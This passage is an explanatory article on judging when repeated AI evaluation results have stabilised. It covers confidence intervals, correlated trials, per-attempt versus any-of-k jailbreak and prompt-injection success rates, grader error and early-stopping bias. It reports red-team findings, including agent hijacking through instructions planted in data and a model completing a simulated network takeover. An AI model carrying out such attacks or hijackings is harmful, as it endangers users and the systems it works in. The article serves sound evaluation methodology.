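# How to decide when repeated AI evaluation results have stabilised, when the trials are not independent

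## Repeated evaluations, reported rates and three meanings of "stabilised"

Evaluators of AI systems often run the same test many times and report a rate, such as the share of coding problems a system solved or the share of attacks that got past its safeguards. Many of the attack figures come from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system do something its developer has forbidden. The rate changes as results come in, and at some point the evaluators have to stop and publish a number. Deciding whether that number has settled is a statistical problem, and it is harder when the trials are related to one another, as they usually are in red-teaming.

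A trial is one model response, or one run of an agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools), that a grader marks as a success or a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly uses the word for each attempt at a task. In red-teaming, a "success" means that the attacker succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of trials, or of attack goals, that count as successes under a stated rule.

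### Why one trial is not enough

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same answer.

A model run at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different answers from an open-weight model that was asked one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main cause was server load. A server processes requests in batches, whose size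 depends on how many other people are using the service, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. This changes the rounding errors very slightly, which is enough to tip a close choice between two tokens. With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, though generation was slower. Somebody testing a model over the internet normally can't control how the server does these calculations.

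For an agent, one different word early on can lead to a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with two agent programs and two temperature settings. They repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. Runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten evaluations differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where one model's ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

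Those are averages over 500 tasks, which reduces the effect of chance a good deal. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran each of six agent-and-model pairings 52 times on a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation (roughly, the usual distance of a run from the average) of 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, while the averages of all six pairings fell within 0.0095 of each other. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

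Another reason to repeat a security test is that attackers can try more than once. In experiments for NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried to hijack an agent by planting instructions in the data it read. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25 attempts. The two rates measure different things, but the testers could not have obtained the higher one from single attempts.

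### From a rate to an interval

The running average is the rate over all trials so far. It estimates the target rate, which the evaluator wants to know. In the simplest case, the target rate is the share of successes that an endless series of the same trials would produce.

The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically land from the target rate if the evaluator repeated the whole set of trials many times. For an observed rate p from n trials it is

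SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error (SE) shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many trials. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from p − 1.96 × SE to p + 1.96 × SE. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this approach for language models, and Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explains it in plain language.

The "95%" describes the method used to compute the interval. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the target rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that this does not mean one particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

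The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that once the underlying rate is known, the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict another. Tossing a coin ten times gives ten independent trials, but tossing it once and writing the result down ten times gives only one.

The usual interval is unreliable when there are few trials, even if they are independent. If an attack fails ten times out of ten, its observed success rate is 0 and so is the standard error. The interval then contains only 0, but ten failures don't prove the attack impossible. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from 100 trials contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval.

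The Wilson interval reverses the calculation. Take any candidate for the true rate, work out the standard error from the candidate instead of from the observed rate, and keep the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The candidates that survive form the interval. Its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

### What ten attempts can fix

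In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. One test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first to do so. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which is probably why AISI ran only ten.

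The following month AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

If the attempts were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 11% to 60% for 3 in 10, and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. At a true rate of 10.8%, the lower end of the first interval, the standard error over ten attempts would be 9.8 points. The observed 30% is 1.96 standard errors above that rate, so it is only just compatible with it.

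The first result is therefore compatible with a model that completes the attack one time in nine and with one that completes it more than half the time. The doubled score is also weaker evidence of a difference between the checkpoints than it appears. If both had a true rate of 45%, about a quarter of ten-attempt tests would give three completions or fewer, and about another quarter would give six or more.

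None of this makes the improvement doubtful overall, because AISI had other evidence for it. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never completed it. AISI also counted the steps reached in each attempt at "The Last Ones", which gives more information than recording only whether it succeeded. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the completion rate to within a few percentage points, but a single completion is enough to show that the model can complete the attack.

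### An invented campaign

Longer campaigns bring problems of their own, and an invented one is useful for following them through. Suppose a red team has 40 attack templates, reusable prompts into which a tester can insert different forbidden requests. The team makes 25 attempts with each template, 1,000 trials in all, in random, interleaved order, so that attempts from all the templates are mixed together throughout the run. It records 120 successes:

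| Stretch of the run | Trials | Successes | Rate in this stretch | Running average at its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 500 | 52 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Next 400 | 400 | 46 | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| Last 100 | 100 | 22 | 22.0% | 12.0% |

Suppose also that the intraclass correlation within a template is 0.3, meaning that 30% of the variance in outcomes lies between templates. At 0, the choice of template would make no difference, and at 1, all 25 attempts with a template would have the same outcome.

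The attack success rate is 120/1,000, or 12%. The simple formula gives a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/1,000), about 1.03 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 12% plus or minus 2.0 points. This interval is naive because the formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

### Three claims in one word

An evaluator who reports that such a result "has stabilised" could mean that the running average has stopped moving, that the estimate is precise enough, or that the underlying rate is not changing. People easily confuse these claims. Each needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true while another is false.

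The weakest of the claims is that the running average has stopped moving. This can be seen on a chart, but it describes only the trials already done. It is weak partly because a running average flattens as each new trial becomes a smaller share of the total. If AISI had made ten more attempts with the first checkpoint and again seen three completions, the running average would have been 30% after both ten and twenty attempts. The Wilson interval for 6 completions in 20 attempts would still run from about 15% to 52%.

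How precise an estimate needs to be depends on its purpose. A margin of plus or minus 2 points is enough to check whether an attack success rate is below 30%, but too wide to distinguish 11% from 12%. An evaluator who claims that an estimate is precise enough therefore has to state a tolerance, preferably before seeing the data, and show that the uncertainty falls within it. An estimate can meet its tolerance while the running average is still changing. In the invented campaign, the running average rose by 1.1 points over the last 100 trials, which would be visible on a chart. If the naive interval were correct, the estimate would still meet a tolerance of plus or minus 3 points.

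The claim that the underlying rate is not changing concerns the system under test and the conditions around it. The underlying rate is the chance of success that the system and test set-up produce at a given time, however well it has been measured. A saved checkpoint in a fixed test environment may have a constant rate, but ten attempts will still leave a very wide interval around the estimate. Running more trials narrows that interval but does not solve the separate problem of a changing system.

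The opposite case is more dangerous because the report looks better. Suppose a developer replaces the model behind an internet service halfway through a test of 10,000 independent trials, and the attack success rate rises from 5% to 15%. The pooled result will be about 10%, with an interval of plus or minus 0.6 points by the simple formula. This is a precise estimate of the average over two systems, but it is wrong for both the model the evaluators began with and the one users now have.

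Such changes can happen without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names, but they could not fix the builds, load or routing behind the hosted models, and they warn that their measured variation includes whatever changed during the runs. The test environment can also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If an evaluator's machines become busier during a long campaign, the measured success rate could shift even if the model stays the same.

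AISI's two results show a milder version of the problem because they come from different checkpoints. AISI notes that its estimates can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model. Someone who saw only the product name might pool the attempts and report 9 completions in 20, or 45%. The larger sample would give a narrower interval, but the pooled rate may not match the true rate of either checkpoint.

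The same doubt applies to the invented campaign. By trial 900, its running average had moved only half a point over the previous 400 trials, and many evaluators would have called that stable. The next 100 trials then succeeded at about twice the earlier rate. That could be luck, an uneven mix of templates near the end, or a real change in the system. An evaluator who kept only the total of 120 successes in 1,000 trials could not have noticed the jump.

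## Choosing the rate to be estimated

A running average can settle only on a definite quantity, so the red team in the invented campaign has to decide what its 12% "attack success rate" estimates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that papers on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse) use this term for several different quantities, often without saying which. They want researchers to state what counts as a success, which goals the rate covers and under what conditions the attacker works. In practice, an evaluator has to decide how to combine repeated attempts, whether the claim extends beyond the prompts tested, and what to hold constant during the run.

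### Per-attempt, any-of-k and all-of-k rates

Suppose a tester sends the same request to a model k times, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The tester could report any of these rates:

| Rate | What it measures | Formula | If p = 1% and k = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | p | 1% |
| Any-of-k | Chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 98% |
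| All-of-k | Chance that all k attempts succeed | p^k | practically 0 |

For a whole set of requests, the evaluator works out the chosen rate for each request and averages the results.

All three rates are equal when k is 1. As k increases, the any-of-k rate rises and the all-of-k rate falls, even though the model is the same. An evaluator who keeps attacking the same requests and updates the share broken at least once is therefore estimating a quantity that changes with each attempt. The any-of-k rate can settle only at a fixed k. To estimate it more precisely, the evaluator can test more requests or repeat the whole block of k attempts.

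The last column of the table shows an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of 392 failures in a row is 0.99^392, or about 2%, so the chance of at least one success is about 98%. The number 392 comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. For their own method, they drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick one for the judge to grade. They reported a success rate of 89%, which is in effect an any-of-392 rate. For the rival method, they drew a single response to each request and reported 31%, which is a per-attempt rate. The gap between the two figures is therefore not evidence that either method is better.

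Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition alone. They used the same 100 requests and 49 decoding settings (temperature and similar controls), but drew 49 responses to each request at each setting. With the 13B model, the per-attempt rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them went from practically no chance to a small one. A request with a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts, while a request with no chance stays at zero. The average success rate for single attempts can therefore stay level while the any-of-49 rate climbs, and nobody can calculate one from the other without knowing how much the chance of success varies between requests.

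In another test, the same researchers sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. An earlier study of 17 attack methods reported a success rate of 88% for the best method against this model, also with about 50 attempts per request. Its baseline was 31%, from unmodified requests with one response each. The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. But an attack method that uses 50 attempts should be compared with 50 repetitions of the unmodified request, not with a single response.

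Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, saw a similar effect at temperature 0.8, the default of the software they used. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. With one response per request, none of their three automated judges had found any successes. With 100 responses per request, a keyword check, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, found at least one success for every request. A trained classifier found at least one for 80% of requests, and a language model that followed written scoring instructions did so for 50%. In an informal manual review, the share was about 42%.

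These are all any-of-100 rates, and each is compatible with a wide range of per-attempt rates. A result of 50% means that 25 of the 50 requests succeeded at least once. The per-attempt rate could then be anywhere from 0.5%, if each of those 25 succeeded exactly once (25 successes in 5,000 responses), to 50%, if each succeeded every time (2,500 successes). No request succeeded in the single-response test, which suggests that the per-attempt rate was near the low end. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only once, so they could not measure how much the 50% would vary between runs.

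Published results for newer models follow the same pattern. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the attack success rate against that model was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The last figure is well below the 99% that the formula would give if every attack had the same 4.7% chance of success.

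Developers don't all report the same k. In safety documents from spring 2026 that VentureBeat compared, Anthropic gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and for 1 and 200 on other tests, while OpenAI gave a single score. Comparing rates at different values of k is usually uninformative, unless the system that faced more attempts has the lower rate. More attempts can't lower an any-of-k rate, so that system would also be ahead if both faced the same number, whether the smaller or the larger. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Schneier (2026) reports that a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while 15 attempts succeeded only 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the method with more attempts had the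 higher rate, and the extra attempts alone could have caused the difference.

The right rate depends on how the reader will use it. A company that wants to predict how many harmful responses a million requests will produce needs the per-attempt rate. The any-of-k rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, working in a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The any-of-k rate also suits tests of whether a model can do something at all. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which describes software for ending evaluations early, treats one success in k attempts as different in kind from consistent failure.

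People who rely on an agent to work every time need the all-of-k rate. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing it ten times out of ten, if the runs are independent. In a response to NIST, researchers at Princeton University used over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models to argue that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. For a safeguard, the all-of-k rate is the chance that it stops all k attacks, which equals 100% minus the attacker's any-of-k rate.

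The invented campaign's 12% is a per-attempt rate. Based on the total alone, the 120 successes could have come from as few as 5 of the 40 templates or from all 40, so the share of templates that worked at least once in 25 attempts could be anywhere from 12.5% to 100%.

### These prompts, or prompts like them

An evaluator also has to decide whether the rate describes only the prompts in the test or the wider population they came from. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on the broader universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The two estimates may be almost the same, but generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it has to account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models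 can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population, as NIST's *New Report* notes.

The fixed-set rate is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a patch has reduced successes on an internal test suite, or for a customer whose contract names a particular suite. A regulator who wants to know how the system will handle untried prompts needs the population rate. The choice also affects which extra data would help. An evaluator can measure the fixed-set rate as precisely as desired by repeating the same prompts enough times. Repetition improves an estimate of the population rate only up to a point, because another thousand attempts with the same 40 templates provide very little information about how the system would handle a new one.

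Anyone making a claim about a population must also define that population, which is fairly easy when a program writes the attacks. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had a language model generate 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times. Many had success rates near zero, while others succeeded much more often. The average of the 384 rates estimates the chance that a new attack from this generator will succeed on a single try. It does not cover attacks written by people or by a different generator.

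Human red-teamers look for weaknesses and change their approach when they find one. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, this kind of open-ended search is good for discovering failures but can't be used to estimate how common they are without a model of how the testers sampled their attacks.

Even a fixed list of prompts may not represent the category it is meant to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts that another team had written to represent forbidden political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, answering seven might break it, and answering the other two clearly wouldn't. An evaluator could measure the success rate on those ten prompts very precisely and still not know how often the model breaks the policy.

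Either target is legitimate for the invented campaign. If the red team only wants to know how often its 40 templates work, it has already tested the full set. If it wants to say how the model handles templates of this kind in general, the 40 are a sample, and the team has to explain how it chose them. Readers of a safety report will probably assume the wider claim, so the population rate is the campaign's target from here on.

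### What has to stay fixed

The target rate also depends on the model version, the decoding settings, the judge and the attacker's budget, so changing any of them during the run can change the target. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that omitting such details can make two rates look comparable when they estimate different things. The effect of a change in decoding settings can be hard to notice. In the experiment with 49 settings, an evaluator who watched only the per-attempt rate would have missed most of temperature's effect on the any-of-49 rate.

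The judge needs particular care, because extra trials don't remove its systematic errors. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If the judge in the invented campaign has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a reported rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of about 8%. More trials would narrow the interval around 12% but would not move it closer to 8%.

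These errors can also differ between systems. In an example from the same paper, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge grades 80% of each system's responses correctly. But it reports 60% for one because its mistakes there are mostly false successes, and 46% for the other because its mistakes there are mostly missed successes.

Any-of-k rates magnify the effect of a judge's false positives, since each failed attempt is another chance for one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would credit 39.5% of goals with a success after 50 failed attempts. In their main experiment, one attack method ranked first of eight under the keyword check, with a success rate of 96.0%, and last under the language-model judge, with 2.7%. Replacing the judge halfway through a campaign could therefore shift the measured rate much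 more than any change in the model. A team that has saved every response can regrade them all with one judge.

The attacker's budget includes the number of attempts and any help the attacker gets between them, such as feedback. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on another open-weight model, Vicuna. The first, allowed one response per request, scored 32%, and the second, allowed up to 25, scored 64%. When they allowed both methods five responses, the first rose to 66% and the second fell to 16%. The change also cut the second method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. An evaluator who chooses the budget after the evaluation can pick whichever one gives the most convenient answer. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the budgets beforehand and reporting results at several of them.

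### Attacks that stop at their first success

Many evaluators stop attacking a goal once an attempt succeeds, which saves money and does no harm if they want an any-of-k rate. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), for example, ends each run at the first success or after five attempts, and reports the share of runs that succeeded within one, three and five attempts. A sixth attempt or a second success would not change those shares.

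If the evaluator computes a per-attempt rate by pooling all the attempts, stopping early makes that rate too low. Easy goals get only an attempt or two, while hard goals use most or all of their budget, so the pool contains too many attempts at hard goals.

The invented campaign avoided this by making all 25 attempts with every template. To see the size of the effect, suppose that 8 of the 40 templates succeed 48% of the time and the other 32 succeed 3% of the time, with independent attempts within each template. The 8 strong templates would produce 8 × 25 × 0.48 = 96 successes and the 32 weak ones 32 × 25 × 0.03 = 24, which matches the campaign's total of 120. These rates also fit its intraclass correlation of about 0.3.

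Now suppose the team had stopped each template at its first success. A template with success probability p would use an average of

(1 − (1 − p)^25) / p

attempts, which is about 2.1 for a strong template and 17.8 for a weak one. The team would make about 585 attempts in total. It could expect successes from all 8 strong templates and about 17 of the weak ones, or 25 successes. The pooled rate would be 25/585, about 4.3%, roughly a third of the true 12%.

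Averaging the templates' individual rates does not solve the problem. A template that happens to succeed on its first attempt stops with a rate of 100%, even if its true chance is 3%. The average of the 40 rates would be about 21%, which is far too high.

| Expected result | All 25 attempts made | Stopped at first success |
|---|---|---|
| Successes divided by attempts, pooled | 12% | 4.3% |
| Average of the templates' individual rates | 12% | 21% |
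| Success rate on first attempts only | 12% | 12% |
| Templates with at least one success in 25 attempts | 63% | 63% |

Readers can make the same error when using published summaries. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* also gives the average number of attempts per run, counting the full budget for a failed run. A reader who divides the success rate by this average to get a per-attempt rate will get the pooled rate instead.

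If the runs have already stopped early, the first attempts still give a fair estimate of the per-attempt rate, though in this example there are only 40 of them. The team can also use the attempt number of each first success. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does this with survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. Its "discovery function" gives the share of goals broken at or before each attempt, which is the any-of-k rate for every k up to the budget. For the invented templates it would be 12% after one attempt, 31% after five, 41% after ten and 63% after 25. The curve shows how success depends on the number of attempts, while the standard rate, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, counts a success the same whether it took one query or the whole budget.

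Early stopping also makes the team dependent on the judge it used at the time. If that judge wrongly counts a response as a success, the run ends, and the team has no later responses to grade with a better judge. A team that wants to report both per-attempt and any-of-k rates should therefore make every attempt in the budget, even after a success.

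## Checks on the running average

Once evaluators have chosen the target rate, they usually judge whether its running average has settled by looking at a plot, checking that the average changed by less than some amount over the latest trials, or checking that it stayed within a band around its final value. The running average tends to flatten as trials accumulate, which affects all three checks.

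### Reading a plot by eye

The simplest check is to plot the running average against the number of trials and look for a plateau. This check has no rule or parameters, so the answer depends on who is looking and on how the software draws the chart. For example, a rise from 10.9% to 12.0% is almost invisible on an axis from 0 to 100% but looks steep on one from 10% to 13%.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of agents that try to reproduce known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, contains a typical example. The agent reproduced 56 of 100 vulnerabilities in one run and 52 in a second. Eleven succeeded only in the first run and seven only in the second, so 63 succeeded at least once. The researchers then re-ran only the cases that had failed both times. The third run added one success and further runs added none, so they concluded that the set of successes had converged after three runs.

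The resulting 64% is an any-of-k rate, which can rise but never fall, so its curve looks flat once the easy cases have succeeded. If the agent reproduces a vulnerability in 1% of runs, ten more runs would all fail to reproduce it about 90% of the time. The plateau therefore doesn't show whether the agent reproduces the remaining vulnerabilities rarely or never. It also doesn't measure the per-run rate, for which the study has two complete runs.

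### Why the curve flattens

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. After n trials, the total number of successes is (n − 1) times the old average, plus the new outcome. Dividing by n gives

new average = old average + (new outcome − old average) / n

Each new trial therefore moves the average by the gap between its outcome and the old average, divided by n, the number of trials including the new one. In a run with an average of 10.9%, a success adds about 9 percentage points at trial 10 but only 0.1 points at trial 901. The curve would flatten in this way whether the system is constant, is slowly getting weaker, or is one the developer has just replaced.

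The window rule turns the search for a plateau into a formula. It declares the rate stable if the running average changed by less than x over the last w trials. The evaluator chooses x and w, and usually a minimum number of trials before the first check. Adding up the effect of w trials gives

change in average = (w/n) × (rate in the last w trials − average before them)

In a run of 1,000 trials, a window of the latest 100 makes up a tenth of the data (w/n = 0.1). If the average of those 100 trials differs from the average of the earlier 900, the running average shifts by only a tenth of that difference.

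In the invented campaign, the last 100 trials succeeded 22% of the time, against 10.9% before. The difference is 11.1 points, but the average moved only 1.1 points, from 10.9% to 12.0%. A rule that allows a change of less than 2 points would call the rate stable. It would do the same for a wide range of other endings:

| Successes in the last 100 trials | Running average after 1,000 trials | Change from 10.9% | Result under the 2-point rule |
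|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | −1.1 points | Stable |
| 11 | 10.9% | 0.0 points | Stable |
| 22 (the actual result) | 12.0% | +1.1 points | Stable |
| 30 | 12.8% | +1.9 points | Stable |
| 31 | 12.9% | +2.0 points | Not stable |

If the developer had blocked every attack from trial 901 onwards, the attack success rate would have counted as stable under the rule, at about 10%. After more than 5,000 trials, the average always passes a 2-point rule with a window of 100. The last 100 trials are less than 2% of the total, so they can't move the average by 2 points even if their outcomes are all the opposite of every earlier one.

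Early in a run, the same rule has a different weakness. Suppose the true rate is a constant 12% and the trials are independent. At trial 200, the average will have moved by less than 2 points over the last 100 trials more than half the time, although the 95% interval is still about plus or minus 4.5 points. In general, the standard deviation of the change over the last w trials is

√(p(1 − p) × w / (n(n − w)))

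For a rate of 12% and 1,000 trials, the change in the running average over the last 100 trials has a standard deviation of 0.34 percentage points, while the standard error of the estimate is 1.03 points. An evaluator who judges the estimate's accuracy by the recent movement of the curve will therefore think the estimate is about three times as accurate as it is, even before allowing for trials that share a template.

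A longer window helps less than one might expect. With a window of 500, the average in the invented campaign moved from 10.4% to 12.0%, and this 1.6-point change still passes the check.

A figure can also appear to settle and then move again. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had language models judge whether documents followed written rules, in groups of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 repeated runs. One rule limited a performance review to 200 words. For this rule, the share of runs that gave the most common justification, normally a particular word count, was 33.4% with 5 runs, 26.8% with 10, 22.2% with 20, 21.4% with 25 and 21.2% with 30. On a plot, these values would probably appear to level off from 20 runs onwards, but the share across all 90 runs was lower, at 19.4%.

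Some of that fall comes from the measure itself, because the most common justification always has a share of at least 20% among five runs but can have a share as low as 1% among 90. The judges' yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, so a plot of the verdicts would have been flat from the start, even though the judges kept giving different word counts for the same document.

### The corridor of stability

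The band rule finds the point after which the running average stays within a chosen band. Its best-known version comes from psychology. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, studied the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together. They defined a "corridor of stability" around the true value, containing the deviations a researcher is willing to tolerate. The "point of stability" is the sample size after which the estimate never leaves the corridor. The researcher has to choose the corridor's half-width and the confidence with which the estimate should stay inside it.

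To find out how large a sample this takes, they simulated a population of one million cases with a known correlation. They drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 cases each and recalculated the correlation after every additional case from the 20th onward. They then traced each sample backwards from its end until the estimate first fell outside the corridor, and recorded the sample size at that point. They repeated this for seven correlations from 0.1 to 0.7 and for half-widths of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20.

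For a true correlation of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.10, 80% of the samples had settled by 238 cases and 95% by 446. With a half-width of 0.20, 80% had settled by 57 cases. Schönbrodt and Perugini advised that samples should approach 250 cases in typical research, because published correlations in the field average about 0.21.

That number applies to correlations and can't simply be carried over to success rates, but a similar calculation is possible. If trials are independent and the rate is constant, the chance that the running average is outside the band at trial n or at any time afterwards is about twice the chance that it is outside at trial n. The required number of trials is then approximately

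n = (z/d)² × p(1 − p)

where d is the half-width of the band and z is 1.645, 1.96 or 2.24 for a confidence of 80%, 90% or 95%. For a rate of 12% and a band of plus or minus 2 points, this gives roughly 700, 1,000 and 1,300 trials. The middle figure is also the number of trials at which the ordinary 95% interval shrinks to plus or minus 2 points. The corridor therefore contains much the same information as a confidence interval and depends on the same assumptions.

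Researchers can use the simulation to plan how long a run should be if the population stays the same and the cases are independent, but not to check whether either condition holds in a particular run.

It also measures distance from the true value, which Schönbrodt and Perugini knew because they had set it. Evaluators don't know the true rate, so they centre the band on the final average. Schönbrodt and Perugini did the same in an example with real questionnaire data. The correlation between two scales fell from 0.69 after 20 participants to 0.26 after all 274, and stayed within 0.1 of that final value from participant 161 onwards. If the study had continued and the correlation had kept falling, the band would have moved with it and the point of stability would have come later.

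A band around the final average also has the flaw that the running average always ends inside it. In the invented campaign, a band of plus or minus 1 percentage point around the final 12.0% runs from 11.0% to 13.0%. The running average was still below the band at trial 900, so it entered during the last 100 trials. The rule would place the start of stability in those 100 trials, even though the success rate doubled during them.

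### Sarkar's audit of his own rule

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found this flaw in his own work. He had asked eight variants of open models to list the parts of prompts, such as rules and conditions, and had repeated each request two to five times. To find out how many runs a user would have to average before the number of parts settled, he looked for the smallest number of runs after which the running average stayed within a tolerance of the average over all runs.

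With five runs, the average after the fifth run is the average over all runs. If a sequence had not settled earlier, the rule compared that average with itself and passed, so no result could count as "did not stabilise". Of 98 combinations of prompt and model, 48 passed only in this way.

The tolerance had a second problem. The documentation described it as relative to the long-run average, which would make it 5% of that average. The code used an absolute tolerance of 0.05 parts. Suppose a model lists 10 parts in one run and 11 in the next. The average is 10.5, so the first run is off by 0.5. This is within 5% of 10.5, which is 0.525, but it is ten times the absolute tolerance. As the long-run averages ranged from 5.3 to 18.0 parts, the choice made a large difference:

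| Outcome | Absolute tolerance (0.05 parts) | Relative tolerance (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled before the last run | 50 of 98 | 80 of 98 |
| Passed only at the last run | 48 of 98 | 18 of 98 |
| One model, qwen3-coder-next, settled before the last run | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The same outputs can therefore be read as showing that about half of the combinations settled or that about four fifths did. Sarkar says that nothing in the data favours either reading. He concludes that his design can't support any claim that a fixed number of repeated runs is enough. He also notes that the number of parts is only a stand-in for whatever a user would compute from the output.

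Sarkar audited seven claims and assumptions, and the only one that remained strongly supported was that a particular model was the least reproducible of the eight. When he redrew the set of prompts at random and ranked the models again, that model stayed last in 99% of the draws, while the top two each kept their place in only 68%. Some prompts had been measured in more than one round, and a different but equally reasonable rule for combining the rounds lowered the share of perfectly repeatable combinations by 7.1 percentage points. He couldn't repeat the whole study because the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models within ten weeks. He could check his stability rule only because he had saved the individual outputs.

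Schönbrodt and Perugini's simulation had a similar problem with units. According to nicebread's *corEvol*, the repository for the corrected code, a misplaced parenthesis made the program measure the corridor's width on the ordinary correlation scale, although the paper described a transformed one. For a correlation of 0.7, a half-width of 0.10 and 80% confidence, the required sample is 66 on the ordinary scale and 261 on the transformed one. Schönbrodt and Perugini later argued that the ordinary scale was the better choice, so their published table still stands, but it doesn't match the method the paper described.

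### Repairing the rules

Sarkar's minimum fix is to treat a pass at the last run as undecided, because the series ended before the evaluator could see whether the average would stay in the band. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored and treat it like a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends.

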